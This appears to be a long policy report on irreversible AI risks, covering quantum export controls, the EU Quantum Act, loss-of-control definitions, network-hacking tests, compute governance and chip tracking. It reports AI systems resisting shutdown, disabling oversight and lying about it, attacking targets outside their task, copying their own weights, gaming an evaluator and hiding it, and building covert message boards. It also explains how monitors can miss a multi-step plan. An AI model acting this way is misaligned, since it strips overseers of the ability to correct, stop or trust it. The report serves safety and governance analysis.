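The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced worldwide controls on quantum computers, components and software in September 2024, as announced in *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). Countries with equivalent rules can qualify for an exception. Companies don't need a licence to let foreign employees from countries such as China work with the technology, but according to The National Law Review, they must report this every year. The EU added quantum computers to its own list in November 2025, in a new series for items that countries had not agreed multilaterally to control, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *EU updates dual-use control list*.

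The American rules start with small machines. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, a copy of the relevant entry, gives the lowest tier as 34 to 99 qubits, with errors in no more than one in 10,000 basic two-qubit operations. Errors accumulate, so at that rate a program with 10,000 such operations has a 37% chance of running without one. At ten times that rate, the chance is about one in 20,000. An ordinary computer needs about 275 gigabytes to store the full state of 34 qubits, which fits in the memory of one large server. At 50 qubits it needs 18 million gigabytes. The controls therefore begin with machines that a single server can simulate and that are far too small to break encryption, so for quantum computers, at least, governments acted before the danger arrived.

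Whether the controls work is less certain. The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* describes research by Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su, who argue that the industry is too new to have established supply chains or choke points for regulators to use. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the controls are pushing China to develop its own supply chain faster. That would weaken the controls, but it would also make permanent dominance by one country less likely, since a rival with its own suppliers is harder to shut out.

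Standards can give an early leader a lasting advantage. The German Marshall Fund (2026) expects the countries that build up their quantum industries now to be best placed to set international standards later. Kop (2025), in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*, fears that China will spread standards that carry autocratic norms, partly by making them a condition of development funding. But Kop also expects China and the West to develop incompatible systems, which would be wasteful and perhaps dangerous but would not give either side a permanent victory.

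*Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* also warns that the United States could lock in an inferior technology by regulating too early, with incomplete knowledge. Kop therefore sees a risk of lock-in from acting too early as well as too late, which favours the easily corrected decisions that Collingridge recommended. Export control lists are fairly easy to correct, since the EU updates its list about once a year. It published the latest version on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

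### The EU Quantum Act

The European Commission proposed a Quantum Act on 25 November 2026. Its three pillars are research, bringing quantum technology into use, and keeping systems and supplies secure, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*. The security pillar includes a coordinated move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break.

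Most of the 94-page proposal for an EU Quantum Act is industrial policy. It would let public bodies buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control or from EU-approved partners, and the rule would also cover subcontractors (Stanciuc, 2026, *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*). The proposal has no fixed budget, and both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU must approve it before it becomes law (Xinhua, 2026, *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry*).

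Kop and Forrest had asked for industrial policy and safety rules together. They wanted a certified quality management system for organisations that build quantum technology, a safety mark for high-risk products, and an expert office to assess new developments. They argued for setting technical standards first, as a way to build democratic values into the technology while it is still changing. Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at Innsbruck, and colleagues point out that the draft largely lacks rules on standards, safety or prohibited practices. Kettemann regrets that the Commission did not set out ethical principles while many applications are still in development.

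If Kop's argument is right, this is a serious omission. If the Quantum Act takes as long to pass as the AI Act did, it will become law around the end of 2029, more than halfway through Kop's forecast period for quantum-AI agents. Parliament and the Council can still add safety rules, but they would have to write them for products that mostly don't exist. Meanwhile, the purchasing rule could create the path dependence Kop warns about by tying European buyers to European suppliers before anyone knows which type of hardware is best.

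International principles are developing faster than binding law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on Quantum Technologies in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *Quantum act* (2026). Members can ignore the recommendation, but legislators can use it as a starting point.

### An atomic agency and a constitution

Kop's main institutional proposal is an "Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, carry out inspections and perhaps oversee a treaty. Kop also calls for the United States and China to resume cooperating on technology, which such an agency would probably require.

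Quantum computers have no common material for inspectors to measure, as they measure uranium and plutonium at nuclear sites, because different companies build their qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms or light. Inspectors could still look for the machines themselves, which should be practical while large ones are rare. Blind computing would make inspections harder, because even a cooperative operator may not know what its machine is computing. The agency would have a much harder job with AI, because ordinary chips are everywhere and model weights are easy to copy.

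Kop's technical proposal, "Quantum-Resistant Constitutional AI", builds on *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a model learns to criticise and correct its own answers according to a written list of principles. Kop worries that a quantum-AI agent could search this list for loopholes. He wants developers to write the principles with more logical rigour, prove mathematically that the system follows them, and protect the mechanisms that enforce them against quantum attack.

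Protecting those mechanisms is feasible, since encryption and digital signatures that resist quantum computers already exist. But they only prevent outsiders from tampering and don't make the model follow its constitution, which is the problem that MIRI calls inner alignment. A proof that the model follows it would be more useful, but that needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for a principle like respect for human rights. Quantum search might help an agent find a loophole sooner, but an ordinary AI system could exploit the same loophole, so quantum search isn't the main danger. *Quantum Event Horizon* concedes that a truly superintelligent agent might find a way around any of these measures.

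### Whether quantum-AI adds a threshold

Quantum-AI would bring a new threshold if people could lose control of an AI system with a quantum computer but could still have controlled the same system without one. As long as people can disconnect the quantum computer, they can turn the first system into the second. If the system can prevent this, it must be able to resist people by other means, such as hacking or persuasion, and they have then reached the hard point of no return that others already expect from AI. Kop's argument about agents therefore mostly restates the claim about AI.

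One important exception is that an agent might use the quantum computer to get something it keeps after people disconnect the machine, such as passwords or the private keys that protect other systems. That could leave people unable to stop an AI system they could otherwise have stopped. But this would require a quantum computer that can break encryption, and other systems that still rely on vulnerable encryption. Replacing that encryption in time would remove this danger, but it would not solve the general problem of controlling AI.

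Quantum computers could also bring AI's threshold closer, for example by helping researchers find materials for better chips. A large quantum speed-up in training general-purpose AI would matter more, because it could give whoever had it the kind of lead that Kop fears.

Quantum computers could do permanent damage to secrecy even without AI, because an intelligence service could use one to read stolen messages. Kop seems to find this kind of risk more pressing than rogue agents. Asked in late 2025 about the most immediate danger, he pointed to health records, financial records and government archives that have to stay secret for a long time, as Weldon (2025) reports in *Full-Scale Quantum Computing May Be Years Away. Risk Mitigation Can’t Wait*. He did not name agents or "a science fiction Q-Day", the day a quantum computer can break current encryption.

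## Whether AI systems could resist correction

The argument for a decisive threshold assumes that an AI system could stop people from correcting it, and that it would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, lists three conditions for a loss of control. The system must have capabilities that can undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have put it somewhere it has, or can get, the access to do harm. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, names the first two.

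Governments and companies can influence the third condition most easily, by withholding access. But it depends partly on the first, because a system that is good at hacking can get access nobody gave it.

### Degrees of loss of control

The safety report broadened its definition of loss of control in 2026. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The 2026 edition also includes cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording.

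If an AI system spread through a country's networks and removing it took a year and 100 billion dollars, the incident could count as loss of control under the newer definition. It would not be a point of no return, because people would have regained control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plans on this distinction between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible.

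*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. It classifies 12 scenarios from earlier writing by severity (how many people they harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt).

| Degree | Harm | Whether people can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, too little to count as a national emergency | Yes, fairly easily |
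| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The worst possible, such as human extinction | No |

Only strict loss of control is irreversible. However, the scheme has no obvious place for an outcome that is permanent but mild, such as people living comfortably under AI systems they can never again overrule. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for such an outcome, since it expects severity to vary among cases where control is impossible to regain.

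Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They want governments and companies to prevent a trigger from taking effect for as long as this state lasts. That would be hard, because even a 2% yearly chance of failure adds up to a 64% chance over 50 years. Keeping the 50-year chance below 5% would require a yearly chance of about 0.1%. But entering this state is not itself a point of no return, because people could leave it by taking away the systems' access.

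### Breaking into a network

In February, the safety report found that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not enough to allow loss of control. Agents failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. They could not reliably complete some steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks at companies that rent out computing power. Some of this evidence came from models that were already old, including GPT-4o.

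Hacking ability has improved a great deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it on simulated computer networks called *cyber ranges*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network in AISI's tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now taken over its hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing this network.

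| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be very high. GPT-6 Astra typically worked for almost two days without human help, so the older finding that agents can't work independently for long no longer holds for tasks of this kind.

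The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. With OpenAI's safeguards switched on, a member of the public might get much less out of the same model. For loss of control, the missing security team matters more, because a system that resists correction has to stay in a network while people try to remove it, and the test measured only whether the models could get in.

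Whether people could remove such a system depends on how fast it spreads and how fast they find it. Suppose an escaped system starts as ten copies. If each copy makes 1.2 more, on average, before people delete it, there will be about 62 copies after ten rounds. If each makes 0.8, there will be about one. This is a real threshold, like the one between an outbreak that dies out and an epidemic, but people can move it by finding copies sooner. The safety report describes one laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Nobody was looking for the copies, so the study is weak evidence of which side of the threshold a real escape would fall on.

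### Experiments on shutdown

The best-known experiments on whether models resist being switched off come from Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish had models solve simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, each model received a warning that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model could allow the shutdown or interfere with it.

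In an early version of the test, OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even though it was instructed to allow it. Later tests covered more models and wordings of the instructions. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all interfered at least sometimes, and the highest rate was 97% of runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models interfered with the shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade then clarified its own instructions, and interference became less common, but some models, including Grok 4, still interfered.

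Other results are hard to explain by confusion alone. Models interfered with the shutdown more often when the instructions implied that the model would never run again. They were also less likely to allow the shutdown when the order to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it came from the user. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, so a model that was only trying to work out which order ranked higher should have been more likely to comply when the order was there.

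The two explanations overlap. A model that disables an off switch to finish its maths problems is doing what MIRI expects of any persistent system, even if its instructions could have been clearer. If confusion is the cause, clearer rules should solve the problem, but if the cause is persistence that developers train into agents because customers want long tasks done, the problem could get worse as agents improve.

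Wording affects other experiments too. The safety report cites a model that disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but researchers had told that model to reach its goal "at all costs". A more natural test is to give a model an ordinary task and see whether it does anything outside that task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked models only to complete a hacking evaluation. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The attacks took place in a simulation with safeguards off. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but the result does not support the hope that more capable models will automatically stay within their instructions.

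### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, agents did this outside a simulation. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, Rosenbacke and colleagues report, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped the message board they had used to communicate. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built another message board.

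OpenAI says that the incident did not involve Astra, the then unreleased model that later took over AISI's hardest network. The incident is therefore not direct evidence about Astra.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, assessed the incident in its first brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* on 21 September. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. It thinks the immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and conceal what they do. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can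 control more capable agents.

These are essentially the three conditions in the safety report. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglects the established remedy of holding companies liable. The second message board supports both readings. The agents returned to the forbidden behaviour without being told to, which suggests that something in their training or tasks encouraged it. But OpenAI had restarted the tests without making sure that the behaviour wouldn't happen again.

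Negligence at one company can't be the whole explanation, because similar things happened elsewhere. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. At that rate, a million test runs would produce about 28 incidents. AISI gave agents internet access for a hacking test, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). However, all three organisations were testing hacking ability, so these cases may not show how often agents misbehave in office work.

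### Monitoring

Barrett and colleagues analyse control of AI as safety engineers analyse other dangerous systems. Operators need sensors to see what the system is doing, some means of acting on it, and an accurate understanding of how it works. Delays in any of these can be enough to lose control. An off switch provides a means of acting, but it is of little use if operators don't know when to press it.

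AI agents are often monitored by another AI model, which reviews their actions and written reasoning and can block an action before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, models can solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that oversight is becoming more important because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

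Monitoring can weaken without an immediate loss of control. According to the safety report, an AI system would probably have to combine several capabilities over a long time, which would give monitors many chances to catch it. Suppose a plan takes ten steps and a monitor has a 50% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The whole plan then has a 0.1% chance of going unnoticed. If the monitor's chance of noticing each step falls to 10%, the plan's chance of going unnoticed rises to 35%. The risk therefore stays small until monitoring has weakened considerably, then grows quickly. This calculation is too optimistic if the monitor misses all ten steps for the same reason, for example because the system never writes down what the plan is for.

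The published tests also leave out the strongest models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

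These employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their fears deserve some weight. But the report gives no failure rates or test designs that others could use to judge how hard the models were to control. It also describes companies that are still deciding whether to release their models and could presumably still turn them off.

### Whether any of this is irreversible

People stopped every incident described here. OpenAI discovered what its agents had been doing and shut down the service they were using. It later paused training a second time after agents left an isolated test environment and probed government websites, as Ruiz reports in the newsletter *Did OpenAI lose control?*. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and then resumed most of its work. In Stix and colleagues' terms, these incidents look like deviations. If the intrusions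 leaked anyone's private data, that harm is permanent, but it doesn't amount to a permanent loss of control.

The agents' second message board shows that a behaviour can return after people think they have stopped it. It doesn't show that the agents could prevent people from stopping them, because they rebuilt the board only after OpenAI restarted the tests. The shutdown experiments have a similar limit, because a model interfered with an off switch on the researchers' computer, which they could still have unplugged.

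The incident at OpenAI, the four at Anthropic and the one at AISI all ended under human control, but six cases provide little reassurance on their own. If they were a random sample of similar incidents, they would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to a 39% chance that people could not end the next one. That figure is too high for today's agents, because their operators own the computers they run on and can cut the power. This control over the hardware provides most of the reassurance, and it would provide less for a future agent that could run on computers its operators don't know about.

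Counts of known cases also omit any system that has successfully hidden. OpenAI's delay in understanding its agents' network traffic shows that a case can go unrecognised for a while. An undiscovered system is not necessarily beyond control, though, since people might be able to stop it easily once they found it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the available tests, rates the evidence that loss of control is plausible as weak. It attributes this weakness to immature testing methods and warns against concluding that the risk is low. The same judgment seems right for irreversibility. The evidence from 2026 makes the first step, a system getting into places where it shouldn't be, much more credible than it was a year earlier, but it includes no example of the last step, in which people know about a system, want to stop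 it and can't.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful test would start where AISI's stopped. Evaluators could put a capable model in control of a simulated network, tell a professional security team to remove it, and record how often the team succeeds and how long it takes. If defenders reliably removed each new generation of models, and their advantage didn't shrink, the case for a hard point of no return would be much weaker. If they began to fail even with a plan and good tools, that would be strong evidence for it, obtained while the model was still isolated.

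Shutdown experiments would be more informative if researchers told the model plainly that stopping takes priority over the task, and varied how much of the task would be left unfinished. If the model still interfered with shutdown, and did so more often when the unfinished work was more valuable, that would suggest it was pursuing a goal. Researchers would also need a setting that the model doesn't recognise as a test. According to the safety report, models now regularly recognise tests, so good behaviour in an obvious one proves little.

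AI companies could test whether they can stop their own agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that if nobody has used or tested an authority to stop a system, that authority is "a claim, not a fact". A company could pick an agent at random, order staff who don't normally work with it to find and stop every copy, and have an outside observer time them. OpenAI would have failed such a drill in May 2026, when its staff did not yet understand what their own agents were doing. Passing would show only that those staff could stop that agent, so the company would have to repeat the drill with each stronger model.

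## Whether chips, model weights and methods can be brought back under control

An AI company can cut the power to agents that run on its own computers. Restraining AI in general is harder for a government, because the chips, weights and research methods belong to many companies in many countries. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI (not the Barnett whose company criticised MIRI's book), has listed in detail the ways governments could fail. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether major governments could still restrict AI development enough if they came to see its risks as unacceptable. He argues that even a government that sees no need for restrictions today should want to keep the option.

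### The regime

Barnett assumes a regime based on a draft international agreement that he and three co-authors published in 2025. States would ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, called the *compute threshold*. To enforce the ban, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips from the factory to those centres. Better methods would make the threshold useless, so states would also restrict some research, mainly on making AI more capable in general and on training one model across distant sites. Each state would let its rivals check that it was complying.

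People could keep using existing AI systems. The ban targets *catastrophically dangerous* ones, which Barnett defines broadly. A system counts if it could cause catastrophic harm, if it could substantially help develop another system that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either, so a model that is harmless as released may still count.

The monitoring devices should be able to distinguish training from inference without revealing much else. If states didn't trust the devices, they could show each other everything their chips run. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but then nobody would benefit from the chips.

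### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett groups the possible failures, or pathways, under four headings and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | What happens | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot find existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track new chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Somebody defeats the monitoring of chips | Possible |
| Threshold | Developers learn to train models across many small sites | Difficult |
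| Threshold | Algorithms keep getting more efficient | Almost impossible |
| Threshold | New methods, or running models for longer, replace large training runs | Almost impossible |
| Threshold | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | The weights of such a model get out | Almost impossible |
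| Dangerous models | An AI that can keep itself running gets out | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Possible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspection | Possible |
| Politics | Nobody deters or punishes violations | Possible |
| Politics | Power spreads to more states, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

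The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. All five failures he considers almost impossible to reverse involve software or knowledge, which people can copy at almost no cost. He rates chips, treaties and political influence as easier to recover. He considers dependence difficult but not impossible to reverse, which is a milder view than Alfour's idea of a soft point of no return.

Barnett also maps how the failures lead to one another. Eight of them may lead directly to somebody developing a catastrophically dangerous model. Two of those eight, the defeat of monitoring and states' refusal of inspections, are themselves reversible. A diplomatic quarrel that leaders could settle in two years could therefore do permanent damage if somebody trained such a model in the meantime.

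Research restrictions are workable now but could quickly stop working. Only a fairly small number of people can advance the most capable models, so a government could interview them regularly and would probably notice if a rival recruited many of them for a secret programme. Monitoring these people will achieve much less once AI can do the research itself.

If a dangerous AI that could copy itself and find its own computing power escaped, the remaining options would be extreme. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

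### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. If the world had ten million AI chips, they could form at most 200 clusters of 50,000 chips, but 625,000 clusters of 16. Inspectors could visit all 200 large clusters but not all the small ones, each of which would fit in an ordinary room.

Large training runs are also slow and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors have time to notice them. But someone with stolen weights can start using them the same day.

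The difference is shrinking in one respect, because models can now solve harder problems by running for longer. If dangerous results required thousands of chips running for weeks, inspectors could look for those runs in the large data centres they already monitored. But if a few chips were enough, governments would have to monitor inference almost everywhere.

### Why nobody can prove that weights are gone

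A government that discovered a dangerous model might order its developer to delete it. Barnett argues that the developer might be unable to prove to another country that it had obeyed. Training a large model normally involves many copies of the weights on different chips, plus saved versions from earlier in the run. An employee could also have taken a copy before anyone started watching. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which a 1-gigabit internet connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

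Suppose training leaves 200 copies of a model's weights, and inspectors have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They have only a 13% chance of finding all 200. Even if they do, they can't know it, because a search that found everything looks the same as one that missed a copy.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. Tamper-proof records of where the weights went would help, but somebody might still extract the weights by measuring a chip's power use or other physical signals. The developer would find this easiest because it has the hardware.

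But a hidden copy does nothing without chips to run it. If governments monitored every cluster that could run the model, they could contain it without proving that no copy survived. Barnett thinks that might be prohibitively difficult, so he wants to prevent anyone from training such a model.

### How a compute threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Estimates of this improvement range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The high figure comes from a blog post by one of Barnett's co-authors on the draft agreement.

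Suppose a dangerous model would need 50,000 chips today and the regime leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. If the length of the training run and the speed of the chips stay the same, the time until 16 chips are enough is

years = ln(50,000 / 16) / ln(yearly efficiency gain).

The table also shows a more demanding model, which would need five million chips today, and a rate of 1.5-fold a year, which represents research restrictions that mostly work.

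| Yearly efficiency gain | 50,000 chips needed today | 5 million chips needed today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 20 years | 31 years |
| 3-fold | 7.3 years | 11.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 60-fold | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |

How long governments have depends far more on the rate of progress than on how many chips a model needs. At a 60-fold yearly gain, a model that needs a hundred times as many chips gives them only about 13 more months. Slowing progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year gives them more than 12 extra years for the model that needs fewer chips. The restrictions on research, probably the hardest part of the regime to enforce, therefore largely determine how long the rest of it works.

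Governments could also monitor smaller clusters. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to 4 would add 15 months if the yearly gain is 3-fold, but only four months if it is 60-fold. It would also give inspectors many more sites to watch.

The 7.3-year figure depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. It would fall to 5.9 years if chips became 30% faster every year, or to 5.2 years if a secret developer were willing to wait ten times as long for the run to finish, since 16 chips could then do the work of 160. On the other hand, nobody knows whether efficiency can keep improving at a constant rate for seven years, or whether 16 chips would have enough memory to train such a model.

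### Finding the chips

The supply of chips is easier to monitor than their use. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's largest producer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power this year as its American competitor Nvidia. Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

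Outsiders can also estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images. Epoch researchers Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could use. Blurred fan blades in one image suggested that the cooling was running. The researchers then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

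The result was 81,000 *H100-equivalents*, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's capacity today.

A small group without access to the site could find it and roughly measure it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a threshold. But Cottier and Bye's 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a gap about twice the 50,000 chips in the threshold example. Inspectors would need to see inside such a site to rule out a secret training run there.

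Tracking chips that have already left the factory is harder. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that about three million chip dies reached Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company. RAND estimated that their computing power equaled that of about a million H100s, which is about 12 times what Horinger has now. At the time, the highest estimates of smuggling were in the tens of thousands of chips. Barnett cites a later case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is another 50,000 chips.

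China also rents chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts the amount at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out in October, just before the United States moved to block these rentals.

On 15 November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around export controls, which took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres with advanced American chips now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the recipient has an American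 parent company.

The rule shows that a government can still act quickly on chips, but it came too late to affect some models already trained on them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that chips rented outside China were vital to training Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released this summer. Moonshot has since given up a planned $150 million deal to rent chips in Indonesia, but anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 still has the model.

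The rule could also make chips harder to track. Barnett recommends that governments steer small customers towards renting chips remotely, because the chips then stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can find. But Chinese companies that can't rent abroad have more reason to buy from Huawei and keep the chips at home. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observed that Chinese chip production sped up under earlier export controls. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't properly enforce its controls without knowing how China uses its computing power, and recommends requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

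### Training across many small sites

When chips train a model together, they normally exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in the same building. In *distributed training*, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Combining changes every 500 steps instead of every step reduces the data exchanged by a factor of about 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

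AI companies and smaller groups still publish research on such methods. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) over the internet, among participants who did not have to trust one another. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, about 40 times as many, so the project doesn't show that anyone could train a leading model this way.

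Distributed training would let somebody divide a forbidden run among clusters that are each small enough to be legal. This might be manageable on its own, but it becomes much more serious as algorithms improve. Spreading 50,000 chips over clusters of 16 takes 3,125 sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of discovery during the run, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 4%. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, 313 sites are enough, and the chance rises to 73%.

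Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Intelligence agencies could also search directly for distributed training projects. These measures all cost money or reduce privacy, and a capable state might evade them, but they can be used even after people know how to do distributed training.

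### How far behind open-weight models are

Regulators need to know how long a dangerous capability takes to get from the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, to one that anyone can download. This lag is how much warning they have before a company publishes the weights of a model with that capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first closed model that scored as well as each new open one on an index of general capability. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, compares results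 on tests with public and secret questions. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers only hacking.

| Analysis | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 2 months at release |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
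| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, as estimated in July 2026 | 4–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shortest estimates overstate how good open models are, perhaps because developers train for the public tests. Raschka also points out that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A government that could see those models would get more warning than one that relied on public releases.

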